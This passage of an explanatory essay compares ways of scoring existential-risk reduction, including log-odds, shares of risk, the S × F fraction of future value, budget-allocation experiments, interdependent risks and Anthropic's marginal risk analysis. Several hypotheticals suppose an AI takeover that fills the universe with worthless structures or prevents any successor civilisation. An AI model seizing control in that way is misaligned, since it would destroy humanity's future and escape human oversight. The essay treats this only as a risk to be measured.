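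| 1% | 2% | 1.0 | 98% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 8.2 | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 16.7 | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 95% | 4.7 | 5% | 47% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% |

Doubling the odds of survival nearly doubles the chance of survival when catastrophe is almost certain, and nearly halves the risk of catastrophe when survival is almost certain. Odds also avoid the problem Cochrane warned about, where the result depends on whether researchers count deaths or survivors, because doubling the odds of survival always halves the odds of catastrophe.

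The best case for log-odds assumes a particular relationship between effort and success. Yudkowsky had in mind an S-shaped logistic curve, where extra effort hardly changes the chance of success when failure or success is almost certain, and changes it most in between. One simple version sets the odds of survival equal to total effort divided by the difficulty of the problem. A project that adds 10% to total effort then raises the odds by 10%, however difficult the problem is. Two people could agree on that increase even if one thought humanity had a 1% chance of survival and the other thought it had a 90% chance.

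Nobody has shown that existential risk follows this curve. Howes looked for a scale on which every step would justify the same spending, and said he had no good case for using log-odds. Statisticians use log-odds largely for mathematical convenience. But they fit the layers of defence fairly well when the extinction risk is small, because halving any layer's chance of failure then adds about one bit to the log-odds of survival.

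Unlike a proportional gain in the chance of survival, a proportional gain in the odds of survival depends on the other risks. Suppose a project doubles the odds of surviving AI from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the chance from 80% to 89%. If other sources carry a 5% risk, the odds of surviving everything rise by about 71%. If they carry a 99% risk, the odds rise by about 11%.

The value of a bit also depends on the starting chance of survival. Doubling the odds adds about 17 times as many percentage points at a 50% chance as at a 1% chance. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort made more difference then.

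Averaging log-odds over different scenarios can therefore lead to bad decisions. Suppose you think humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%, depending on how hard the problem is. Doubling the odds in only one of these cases adds half a bit to the average log-odds, whichever case it is. But doubling them in the harder case raises the overall chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points, while doubling them in the easier case raises it by 8.3. Averaging the probabilities before converting them to odds avoids this mistake.

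### Progress and size

The main objection to relative reductions is that halving a one-in-a-million risk gets the same score as halving a 10% risk. If 8 billion people would die in either catastrophe, halving the 10% risk saves 400 million lives in expectation and halving the one-in-a-million risk saves 4,000. Measuring the log-odds of surviving each risk separately hardly helps, because halving the smaller risk adds 1 bit and halving the larger adds 1.08. The proportional increase in the chance of survival does reflect the difference, since it is 0.00005% for the smaller risk and 5.6% for the larger.

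Supporters of proportional measures reply that a relative reduction measures progress on a problem, and that multiplying it by the size of the risk gives the value of that progress. Cotton-Barratt's framework does this by making scale a separate factor. Another commenter on Zhang's proposal calculated that a project that removes 5% of a 3% risk is worth about 15 basis points. Zhang expected the easiest projects to model to be large engineering efforts that block a percentage of one particular route to catastrophe. His target was in percentage points, but estimating whether a project met it would often start with a proportion.

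Under this reply, relative reductions still cannot rank work on different risks by themselves, but funders have a reason to record the proportion separately. Hazem's estimate kept the size of the AI risk separate from the proportion of it that the research could remove, so correcting the mistaken risk figure would not have required a new judgement about the proportion.

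## The case for counting the fraction of future value secured

Percentage points and proportional reductions both measure a change in the chance of catastrophe. But that chance matters because of what a catastrophe would destroy, and a project can make the future better or worse without changing the chance. Supporters of counting the fraction of future value secured therefore score projects by their effect on the future's expected value, and treat risk as a stand-in for that value.

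In a 2021 discussion of Zhang's prices, one reader argued for this measure. The reader wrote that if funders use existential risk as a proxy for doing good, a basis point should be worth 1/10,000 of the move from a catastrophic future to a near-optimal one. Funders could then price work that has no effect on existential risk by estimating what share of that move it achieves.

A basis point of survival is worth that much only if a future without a catastrophe is almost certain to be near-optimal. The reader thought it was, but someone else replied that avoiding catastrophe until 2121 is not the same as bringing about an awesome future. If *F* is 10%, as in the earlier example, avoiding catastrophe gets the world, on average, a tenth of the way from catastrophe to a near-optimal future, so a basis point of survival is worth only 1/100,000 of that move.

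### Where risk misleads

Reducing existential risk can even do harm. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten control over citizens, making all later civilisation 5% less valuable.

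Without the government, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × *F*. With it, the expected value is 0.95 × *F*, which is about 4% lower. Yet the government reduces absolute risk by one percentage point and removes 100% of the bioweapons risk. It would be the right choice under Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome. With a 1% risk, the government is worth having only if it makes later civilisation less than 1% worse.

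MacAskill and Assadi split an action's effect into two parts. With a prime marking the value after the action, the change in expected value is

(*S*′ − *S*) × *F* + *S*′ × (*F*′ − *F*)

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making survival more likely, and the part after it is the gain or loss from changing the value of survival. For the world government, these are 0.01 × *F* and −0.05 × *F*. Percentage points of total risk measure only the first part. If none of the projects being compared affects *F*, the second part is zero, and percentage points rank the projects exactly as expected value does.

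Percentage points would also be good enough if every possible future were either almost worthless or close to one very high value. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy. Bostrom had written that existential risk is a less useful concept if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would keep improving until they were close to optimal. MacAskill and Assadi replied with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. Society could end up almost anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted, and a dictator who discovered what was morally best might not care.

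### Catastrophe as a loss of expected value

The idea of measuring catastrophes by expected value predates this debate. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make escape impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, then the catastrophe is the eruption, although the regime had already destroyed most of the future's expected value.

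Under Bostrom's definition, the takeover is the existential catastrophe because it permanently destroyed humanity's potential. But the definition gives no clear answer if people have a slight chance of escaping. If they later escaped and recovered, it would be strange to call the takeover an existential catastrophe, since the loss was not permanent. Yet excluding it would also be strange, because the reasons for preventing it are the same as for other existential catastrophes.

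Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. By this definition, the takeover counts even if people might escape. If they later lose all hope of escape, that is another existential catastrophe.

On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, suppose the future is worth 0.1 before the takeover, and the regime leaves a 5% chance of recovering to 0.1. The takeover cuts the expected value from 0.1 to 0.005, and losing the remaining chance of recovery cuts it from 0.005 to zero. Each event destroys at least 95% of the value that remained, but the takeover destroys 19 times as much in absolute terms. Comparing the two losses requires a fixed denominator, so the fraction of future value uses the best feasible future.

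Expected value can also rise suddenly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called an event that greatly increases it an existential eucatastrophe, after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They called the chance of such an event existential hope. Escaping from the regime would be a eucatastrophe, and the origin of life was probably one. They concluded that people should try to bring about eucatastrophes as well as avoid catastrophes, and a score based on expected value can credit both.

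Greaves thought something very close to this definition might be the best one, but found that it needed clarifying. One problem is that an event can reveal a loss without causing it. In her example, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. When everyone else finds out, their estimate of the future's value collapses, although the damage happened at the takeover. Greaves preferred to count only what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence of. Scores for projects need the same rule, because a researcher who convinces everyone that *F* is 5% instead of 10% halves their estimate of the future's value without making the future any worse.

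Greaves left "large fraction" vague, and thought 90% and 50% were both reasonable. The choice between them affects which events people call existential, but not a score that records the size of the loss.

### Deriving *S* × *F*

The formula *S* × *F* comes from Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), the paper by MacAskill and Philip Trammell that introduced the 0-to-1 scale. They use "value" to mean the difference that intelligent life originating on Earth makes to the value of the universe.

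*S* × *F* leaves out everything that happens before 2100, on the longtermist view that nearly all the value at stake comes later. Without this assumption, it undervalues survival, because each percentage point of extinction risk also means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today.

The expected value of the future after 2100 is then an average over two cases:

*EV* = *S* × (value if humanity survives this century) + (1 − *S*) × (value if it does not)

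Not surviving means something has locked in a future worth about zero, so everything after the plus sign can be dropped. If such a future were worth *C* instead, raising *S* by one point would gain 0.01 × (*F* − *C*) rather than 0.01 × *F*. Setting *C* to 0.001 or −0.001, the limits of near-zero, changes the gain by only 1% in the earlier example, where *F* is 10%. If *F* is 1%, it can change the gain by 10%, and if *F* is 0.1%, it can double the gain or reduce it to zero.

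Getting through this century does not guarantee getting through later ones. Let *L* be the chance that a civilisation that survives this century goes on to survive for much longer, say a billion years. MacAskill and Trammell assume that one that fails to do so achieves almost none of the possible value. This is safe for a civilisation that dies out in 2300, but much less so for one that lasts 500 million years. With this assumption,

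*EV* = *S* × *L* × *F*

where *F* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives both this century and the long period after it.

Finally, they assume that none of the actions being compared can change *L*. Every score can then be divided by *L* without changing the ranking, which leaves *S* × *F*.

Dropping *L* changes the size of the scores. If *L* is 50%, then an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10% give an expected value of 0.04 instead of 0.08. Raising *S* or *F* by a point also adds half as much value as *S* × *F* implies. So *S* × *F* can rank projects correctly while overstating the share of the best feasible future that each one secures.

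The formula also doesn't count the benefit of making later centuries safer, since that would raise *L*. MacAskill and Trammell admitted that people might be able to affect later survival. They expected such work to resemble improving the future more than getting through this century, so they thought including it would strengthen their case for working on *F*.

### Eight times, 36 times or the same

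If *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%, their product is 8%. *S* is 20 percentage points below its maximum, and *F* is 90 below. The table shows three ways to make "equal" improvements to each.

| Improvement | New value of *S* × *F* | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add one point to *S* (80% to 81%) | 0.0810 | 0.0010 |
| Add one point to *F* (10% to 11%) | 0.0880 | 0.0080 |
| Remove 1% of the shortfall in *S* (80% to 80.2%) | 0.0802 | 0.0002 |
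| Remove 1% of the shortfall in *F* (10% to 10.9%) | 0.0872 | 0.0072 |
| Raise *S* by 1% of itself (80% to 80.8%) | 0.0808 | 0.0008 |
| Raise *F* by 1% of itself (10% to 10.1%) | 0.0808 | 0.0008 |

The 8-fold ratio for single points is *S*/*F*, because each factor gets multiplied by the other. The 36-fold ratio for shares of the shortfall is

[*S* / (1 − *S*)] ÷ [*F* / (1 − *F*)]

which has the same form as a ratio of odds, in this case 4 to 1 against 1 to 9. MacAskill and Trammell did not give the last pair in the table, which corresponds to the survival gain. Raising either factor by 1% of itself raises the product by 1%, so on that basis *S* and *F* matter equally.

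The choice between absolute and proportional changes therefore arises again within the measure that was supposed to replace both. It doesn't matter when a project's effects are known. Raising *F* by half a percentage point gains 0.004, whether the change is described as absolute or proportional. A funder who would pay Zhang's $100 million for a basis point of *S* should pay the same for an eighth of a basis point of *F*.

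The choice matters when people compare whole problems before they know what any project would achieve. The 8-fold figure applies if equal effort would add the same number of points to *S* or *F*, and the 36-fold figure applies if equal effort would remove the same share of either shortfall. MacAskill and Trammell preferred to count shares of the shortfall, following Cotton-Barratt's version of the scale, neglectedness and tractability framework. But removing 1% of the shortfall in *F* means making the futures in which humanity survives 9% better on average. That might be much harder than lowering the risk from 20% to 19.8%, and they thought that if their case for working on *F* was wrong, the reason would probably be tractability.

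Solving each problem completely gives the same 36-fold ratio. Eliminating the risk would gain 0.02, while raising *F* to 100% would gain 0.72. MacAskill pointed out that raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. Solving both problems would gain 0.92, which is 0.18 more than the sum of the separate gains, because a better future is worth more if it is also more likely to happen. For small improvements, this extra gain is negligible.

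The ratios are very sensitive to the starting values. The next table recalculates MacAskill and Trammell's figures for the values they considered reasonable and adds their main example.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from one point of *S* | Gain from one point of *F* | Ratio | Gain from 1% of the shortfall in *S* | Gain from 1% of the shortfall in *F* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
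| 80% | 10% | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

For the last row, the original paper gives the two proportional gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801. Both are 100 times too large because they are the gains from removing the whole shortfall rather than 1% of it. The ratio of 9,801 is still correct because both gains are too large by the same factor.

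From the top row to the bottom, the ratio for single points grows about 76-fold, and the ratio for shares of the shortfall grows more than 5,000-fold. So the proportional version is much more sensitive to disagreements about *S* and *F*. MacAskill and Trammell settled on a ratio of about 100.

Both ratios fall below 1 when *S* is lower than *F*. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that introduced the essays, MacAskill acknowledged that the argument does not work for people who think catastrophe is very likely. The argument only requires the chance of survival to be higher than *F*, though one reader took him to mean that it had to be above 90%. For someone who puts *F* at 10%, a point of *S* is worth more than a point of *F* only if they think the risk is above 90%.

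### The top of the scale

Setting *F* at 10% is a stronger claim than it may sound. In an essay, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defined a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of near-term extinction. Anyone who accepts an *F* of 10% must therefore think that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than what humanity can expect if it survives. Moorhouse and MacAskill admitted that their low estimate was not intuitively obvious on this definition. They added that a gamble can be wrong to take even if it is better, since there may be strong moral reasons against risking other people's lives.

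They tested intuitions about the scale by imagining a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. How much this is worth depends on one's moral view. If value grows in proportion to the amount of flourishing, a future that fills the galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as one confined to the solar system, so the utopia scores close to 0. If value has an upper limit and a hundred billion happy people nearly reach it, the utopia scores close to 1.

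MacAskill and Assadi found the upper limit intuitive. By common sense, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of that future. But they did not think an upper limit strongly supported Dichotomy.

Two funders could agree on every fact about the future and still put *F* at 1% and 80% because their moral views differ. If both put *S* at 80%, the funder with the 1% estimate would value one point of *F* as much as 80 points of *S*, while the other would value a point of each equally. Measuring in percentage points of risk avoids this disagreement as long as both funders agree on which outcomes are catastrophes.

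The top of the scale also depends on a choice of percentile. A value of 1 marks the 99.99th percentile, so a few possible futures score above 1. Suppose MacAskill and Trammell had chosen the 99th percentile instead, and a future at that level were half as good as one at the 99.99th. Every value on the scale would double, and *F* would rise from 10% to 20%. A point of *F* would then be worth 4 points of *S* instead of 8, and the 36-fold ratio would fall to 16.

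If the top of the scale were set half as high, every project's score would double, but no project would have become better or worse and the ranking would stay the same. So we can use the measure to compare specific projects without settling exactly where the top is. But the claim that one whole problem is 8 or 36 times as large as another does depend on where the top is.

The top of the scale can also move as people learn more. If they discovered that a given amount of computing power could support far more good than they had thought, the best feasible future would improve, and *F* could fall even though no one had lost anything. To avoid this, MacAskill and Trammell kept the original best feasible future as their standard even when new information changed their expectations.

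### Futures worse than extinction

Extinction has a value of zero on this scale. A future full of suffering could have a negative value, and the definition allows values below −1. MacAskill and Trammell count risks of astronomical suffering under *F*, because these are risks of a terrible future rather than a worthless one. They also assume that *F* is positive overall, since otherwise lowering *S* would be better than raising it.

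The average value of the futures in which humanity survives can be positive even if some of them contain a lot of suffering. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is an 80% chance of a future worth 0.2 and a 20% chance of one worth −0.3. Then *F* is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.1, as before. With an *S* of 80%, replacing the bad futures with ones worth zero would gain 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.048, more than twice the 0.02 from eliminating all existential risk. If the bad futures were worth −1 instead, *F* would be −0.04, and each percentage point of extinction prevented would slightly lower the expected value of the future, even though it would still look like progress when measured in percentage points of risk.

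The sign of *F* therefore depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. MacAskill estimated that bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of comparable goods. But he expected the future to contain fewer bads than missed opportunities for good, so he suspected that improving good futures was generally a higher priority, though he was far from certain.

One reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* thought survival might well turn out badly, because most wild animals may have bad lives and people may create digital minds that suffer. MacAskill agreed with the general point but doubted that wild animals would matter much. The sun produces about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so digital minds that used it could vastly outnumber wild animals.

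Some people think early extinction would not be very bad, or would even be good. Greaves noted that they cannot define an existential catastrophe as something nearly as bad as extinction and would need a different benchmark. They can still use expected value to score projects, but *S* × *F* would not measure what they want to know.

### If someone else inherits the universe

The scale puts extinction at zero because Earth-originating life would then make no further difference to the universe. Human extinction alone might not have that result. MacAskill and Trammell thought it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation, because the planet will remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

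Suppose such a successor has a 50% chance of arising, and its future would be as good as ours. Preventing one percentage point of risk from a pandemic that kills only humans would add half a point to *S*. Preventing one point of risk from an AI that took over permanently and prevented any successor from arising would add a full point. Both reduce human extinction risk by the same amount, but the second secures twice as much future value.

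Aliens complicate the scale further. MacAskill and Trammell thought there was roughly an even chance that they would settle our corner of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. In that case, some of the resources that our descendants use would have gone to good use anyway. Let *f* be the expected value of our future before allowing for aliens, *f*\* the value of the best feasible future, and *A* the share of our resources that aliens would use if we were absent. MacAskill and Trammell assume that we and the aliens would split any resources we both wanted, that both would use them equally well on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Their formula is

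*F* = (*f* − *fA*/2) / (*f*\* − *fA*/2)

If *f* is a tenth of *f*\* and *A* is 50%, *F* falls from 10% to 7.7%.

On those assumptions, however, the formula is wrong. If aliens would use all of our resources just as well as we would, our existence adds nothing, but the formula still credits us with half of *f*. It subtracts what the aliens lose to us and leaves out what we lose to them. Including both gives

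*F* = (*f* − *fA*) / (*f*\* − *f*\**A*/2 − *fA*/2)

and reduces *F* to 6.9%. MacAskill and Trammell were therefore right that aliens lower *F* on this definition of value, and the effect is larger than they calculated. A point of *F* becomes worth about 12 points of *S* instead of 8.

Aliens also change how the scale treats an AI takeover. An AI that filled the universe with worthless structures would take resources that aliens could have used well, so its effect on the universe would be strongly negative rather than close to zero. By the paper's definition, humanity would then have "survived", and preventing the takeover would count as improving *F*. To avoid winning the argument by relabelling AI safety work, MacAskill and Trammell suggested moving the zero point for comparisons with such work from extinction to a takeover by valueless AI that spreads through space.

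Their belief that aliens would still lower *F* after this change is wrong if the AI would take the same share of resources as humans would. The aliens then have the same amount left either way, so their contribution cancels out and *F* goes back to 10%.

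## Other risks in the same period

A project's score can depend on risks it doesn't address. In the earlier example, AI carried a 20% risk this century and all other sources together carried an independent 5%. Eliminating the 5% risk would raise the chance of survival by 4 points, from 76% to 80%. If AI were already safe, the same work would add 5 points, because no other risk would remain. The table repeats the calculation for higher AI risks, with *F* at 10% as before.

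| AI risk | Total risk before and after | Points removed | Share of total risk removed | Survival gain | Fraction of future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% to 0% | 5 | 100% | 5.3% | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 24% to 20% | 4 | 17% | 5.3% | 0.4 points |
| 50% | 52.5% to 50% | 2.5 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 0.25 points |
| 90% | 90.5% to 90% | 0.5 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 0.05 points |

Of these scores, only the survival gain stays the same. The share of total risk removed changes most, falling from 100% to less than 1% for identical work.

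### Removing one of several risks

Eliminating the AI risk instead would raise the chance of survival from 76% to 95%, or by 19 points. The AI risk is four times as large as the other risk, but eliminating it does 4.75 times as much good. Removing a risk is worth its own size multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else, and people are more likely to survive the smaller risk. For two independent risks, the ratio of the benefits is

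[*r*<sub>1</sub> × (1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ [*r*<sub>2</sub> × (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)]

which is the odds of one catastrophe divided by the odds of the other. If the risks are 90% and 10%, one is nine times as large as the other, but eliminating it does 81 times as much good (81 points against 1).

Eliminating both risks in the original example gains 24 points, one more than the sum of the 19 and 4 points gained by eliminating each alone. So reducing one risk increases the points gained by reducing the others. A funder who comes to expect that AI will go well should therefore be willing to pay more for pandemic prevention.

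In Appendix D of *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord discussed how priorities depend on the starting risks. He also noted that this matters very little when all the risks are close to zero, as Elga acknowledged in a forum discussion.

### Dividing a budget

Elga and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. Let *s* be the chance of surviving one of them and *a* its "addressability", the amount by which each dollar raises that chance. Spending *v* dollars on the risk then raises the chance of surviving it to *s* + *a* × *v*. The best plan puts money first into the risk with the lowest value of

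*s* / *a*

The ratio *s*/*a* is the amount of money it would take to double the chance of surviving the risk. A risk deserves priority if money is effective against it or if people are unlikely to survive it. Overall survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so a dollar spent on one risk multiplies overall survival by 1 + *a*/*s*, whatever the other chances are. Ranking risks by *s*/*a*, lowest first, is therefore the same as ranking them by how much a dollar spent on each would raise overall survival.

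The rule can favour the project that looks weaker. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Elga and colleagues pointed out that raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%.

| Score | 4% raised to 9% | 40% raised to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Points off the targeted risk | 5 | 40 |
| Share of the targeted risk removed | 5% | 67% |
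| Rise in the odds of surviving the targeted risk | 137% | 500% |
| Survival gain | 125% | 100% |
| Chance of surviving both risks (1.6% before) | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Most scores calculated for one risk at a time rank the wrong project first. The survival gain is an exception because it measures how much each project multiplies overall survival. Percentage points also rank the projects correctly if they measure total risk, which one project reduces by 2 points and the other by 1.6. It is a mistake to compare points taken off one risk with points taken off another.

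A budget can be large enough that the priorities change as people spend it. Here is an example with three risks and $100 million:

| Risk | Chance of surviving it | Points gained if it gets all the money | Cost of doubling the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 | $50 million |
| B | 40% | 40 | $100 million |
| C | 50% | 25 | $200 million |

The first $50 million should go to risk A, because doubling the chance of surviving it costs the least. That raises the chance to 20%, and doubling it again would cost $100 million, the same as for B. The remaining $50 million should therefore be split equally between A and B. Doubling either chance would then cost $125 million, still less than for C, so C gets nothing.

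| Spending on A, B and C | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| $0, $100 million, $0 | 4% |
| $33.3 million each | 5.2% |
| $100 million, $0, $0 | 6% |
| $75 million, $25 million, $0 | 6.25% |

The worst of the four spending plans in the table puts all the money into B, where it reduces a single risk by the most percentage points.

### How people divide it

To see whether people follow this rule, Elga and colleagues asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Each participant completed six tasks drawn from a set of 120, dividing a hypothetical $100 million among three risks in each task. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much the money could reduce it. The researchers ran the first experiment in November 2023 and analysed the answers of the 783 people who finished it and passed a check of attention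 and understanding.

Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Part of the gap may come from averaging people's answers, since a group split between two extreme plans would look moderate.

Participants also sent too little money to the most likely catastrophes. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people weigh the chance of survival and the effectiveness of money separately, instead of dividing one by the other. The weights that best matched participants' choices were 0.97 for survival and 2.39 for effectiveness, while matching the best allocations required 3.63 and 2.98. So participants gave effectiveness about four-fifths of the required weight, but survival only about a quarter.

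In January 2024 the researchers tested whether a different presentation would help. One group of 797 people saw the same tasks described as increases in the chance of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which is the survival gain that the best plan depends on.

Neither presentation improved the allocations. Both groups' choices correlated closely with those in the first experiment (0.83 and 0.90), and their correlation with the best allocations was 0.52, compared with 0.74 before. The multiplying factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the check, compared with about a third in each of the other groups. Even those who passed did not allocate the money well.

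One of the paper's statistical tests could not have found a difference between groups, because it compared each group's average share of money per risk, and three shares that add up to 100% always average a third. The correlations are better evidence, and a further test that allowed for this constraint found no significant effect either.

Elga and colleagues concluded that the natural way to present projects, one by one with their risk reduction per dollar, is a mistake. They suggested showing decision-makers several complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with the total risk it would leave. The last table in the previous section uses this format, except that it gives the chance of survival instead of the risk, so a decision-maker only needs to pick the highest number. None of the experiments tested this format. The participants were also members of the public, so experienced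 grantmakers might do better.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* tested a related skill with real money. Participants played up to 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which erased their accumulated bonus and stopped them from earning more. In each round they could halve the risk for £0.02, and halve it again for another £0.02. They spent too much on the small risks and too little on the large ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

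A rough calculation shows why equal spending is wrong here. If a player stands to lose £2, halving a 10% risk saves 10p on average, halving it again saves 5p, and a third halving saves 2.5p. A fourth would save only 1.25p, less than it costs. The player should therefore halve a 10% risk three times, a 5% risk twice and a 2.5% risk once, which brings each down to 1.25%. Every halving is a 50% relative risk reduction, so a player who judges by that measure has no reason to spend more on the larger risk.

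### When points can be added

In a forum reply to Elga, Vasco Grilo objected that the experiments used unrealistically large risks. In the paper's illustrated task, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of surviving all of them was below 0.1%. Grilo thought the chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%. He would add up the percentage points each project removes and, if returns did not diminish, spend everything on the project that removes the most points per dollar.

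Grilo argued that treating a cut in one risk as an equal rise in the chance of overall survival is accurate enough if no risk exceeds 10%. With two risks, a small cut in one raises the chance of surviving both by the size of the cut multiplied by the chance of surviving the other. If that second chance is at least 90%, overall survival rises by at least nine-tenths of the cut.

Elga replied with a formula for how much the starting risks matter. If the chances of surviving two risks are *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>, adding a percentage point to *s*<sub>1</sub> is worth *s*<sub>2</sub>/*s*<sub>1</sub> times as much as adding a point to *s*<sub>2</sub>. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, taking a point off the larger risk is worth 10% more than taking a point off the smaller one. With chances of 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when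 people have more than a 90% chance of surviving each risk.

| Chance of surviving the larger risk | Chance of surviving the smaller risk | Extra value of a point off the larger risk |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 10% |
| 80% | 95% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 95% | 850% |

Adding percentage points is therefore safe for most people's estimates of most risks. An error of 10% or 20% is tiny compared with the disagreement over what a basis point should cost, since the answers SoGive collected differed by a factor of more than ten million. But for someone who puts the chance of surviving AI at 10%, reducing AI risk by one point is worth 9.5 times as much as reducing the other risks by one point, and treating the two as equal would badly distort their priorities.

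Having many risks causes a different problem. Ten independent risks of 10% each leave a 35% chance of survival, and reducing any one of them by a percentage point raises that chance by only about 0.39 points. Grilo's rule would still rank the projects correctly, but it would overstate what each one achieves by a factor of about 2.6. It also overstates the benefit in the example of a 1% risk alongside 99% from other sources.

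### Risks that depend on each other

All these results assume the risks are independent. If they are not, the total and every score based on it can change. The next table uses the earlier 20% AI risk and 5% risk from other sources to show what eliminating the 5% risk would achieve under four assumptions.

| Relationship between the risks | Total risk before | Points removed | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|
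| They never strike in the same century | 25% | 5 | 6.7% |
| They are independent | 24% | 4 | 5.3% |
| Both are likelier in a tense century | 23.6% | 3.6 | 4.7% |
| Other catastrophes strike only in centuries that AI also ruins | 20% | 0 | 0% |

For the third row, suppose that this century is equally likely to be tense or calm. International tension raises the AI risk from 10% to 30% and the other risk from 1% to 9%, so the averages are still 20% and 5%. The two catastrophes now overlap more often, which slightly lowers the total risk but makes preventing only one of them less useful. The survival gain also loses its main advantage, because people can no longer calculate it without agreeing on how the AI risk is related to the other risk.

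Working on a common cause can reduce several risks at once. Lowering the chance of a tense century from 50% to 49% would reduce the AI risk by 0.2 percentage points and the other risk by 0.08. Total risk would fall by about 0.25 points, so a funder who counted only the effect on AI risk would miss a fifth of the work's value.

One danger can also contribute to another. *Compound existential risk*, an entry in a forum encyclopedia, gives the example of climate change, which might pose only a small existential risk directly but could set off an AI race by raising international tensions. At Zhang's prices, removing Ord's one-in-a-thousand climate risk is worth at most $1 billion to $10 billion. If Ord's figure covers only direct harm, and climate change also adds 0.1 percentage points to AI risk, that maximum should roughly double.

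Safe AI might make other catastrophes less likely, for example by helping people detect new pathogens. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 40% chance of powerful AI that people control well, and a 40% chance that AI never becomes powerful enough to matter. Without powerful AI, the other risks are 5%, but well-controlled AI would reduce them to 1%. Eliminating them by other means is then worth 2.4 percentage points instead of 4, because AI might have removed much of that risk anyway. This reduction applies only to dangers that arise after powerful AI does.

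Two projects that each remove one point of AI risk can also raise the chance of survival by different amounts, depending on what replaces the catastrophe. Replacing one point of catastrophe with a point of well-controlled AI raises the chance of survival by 0.99 points, while replacing it with a point of no powerful AI raises it by 0.95. That difference is negligible, but if the other risks were 10% with well-controlled AI and 50% without powerful AI, the gains would be 0.9 and 0.5 points.

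A measure against one risk can make another worse. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, observed that people tend to assess and manage one risk at a time. He recommended weighing such trade-offs openly and looking for "risk-superior moves", which reduce several risks together. In the original example, a project that lowers the AI risk by one percentage point could raise the other risks by as much as 1.17 points before total risk rose. Simply adding the points would wrongly put the limit at 1.

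### Risk from other AI developers

AI companies face a similar problem when they decide which safeguards a model needs, because their rivals' models create risk too. A company can judge its model as if it were the only one, or ask how much the model adds to the existing risk.

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now argues that the risk from all developers together is what matters to society, and that the world might become less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on. It therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone.

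Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still requires Anthropic to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. The company may also argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. If it relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

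In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside assessment of the version that introduced this approach, GovAI judged that being honest about constraints was better than retaining commitments that a company would not follow in practice. But GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

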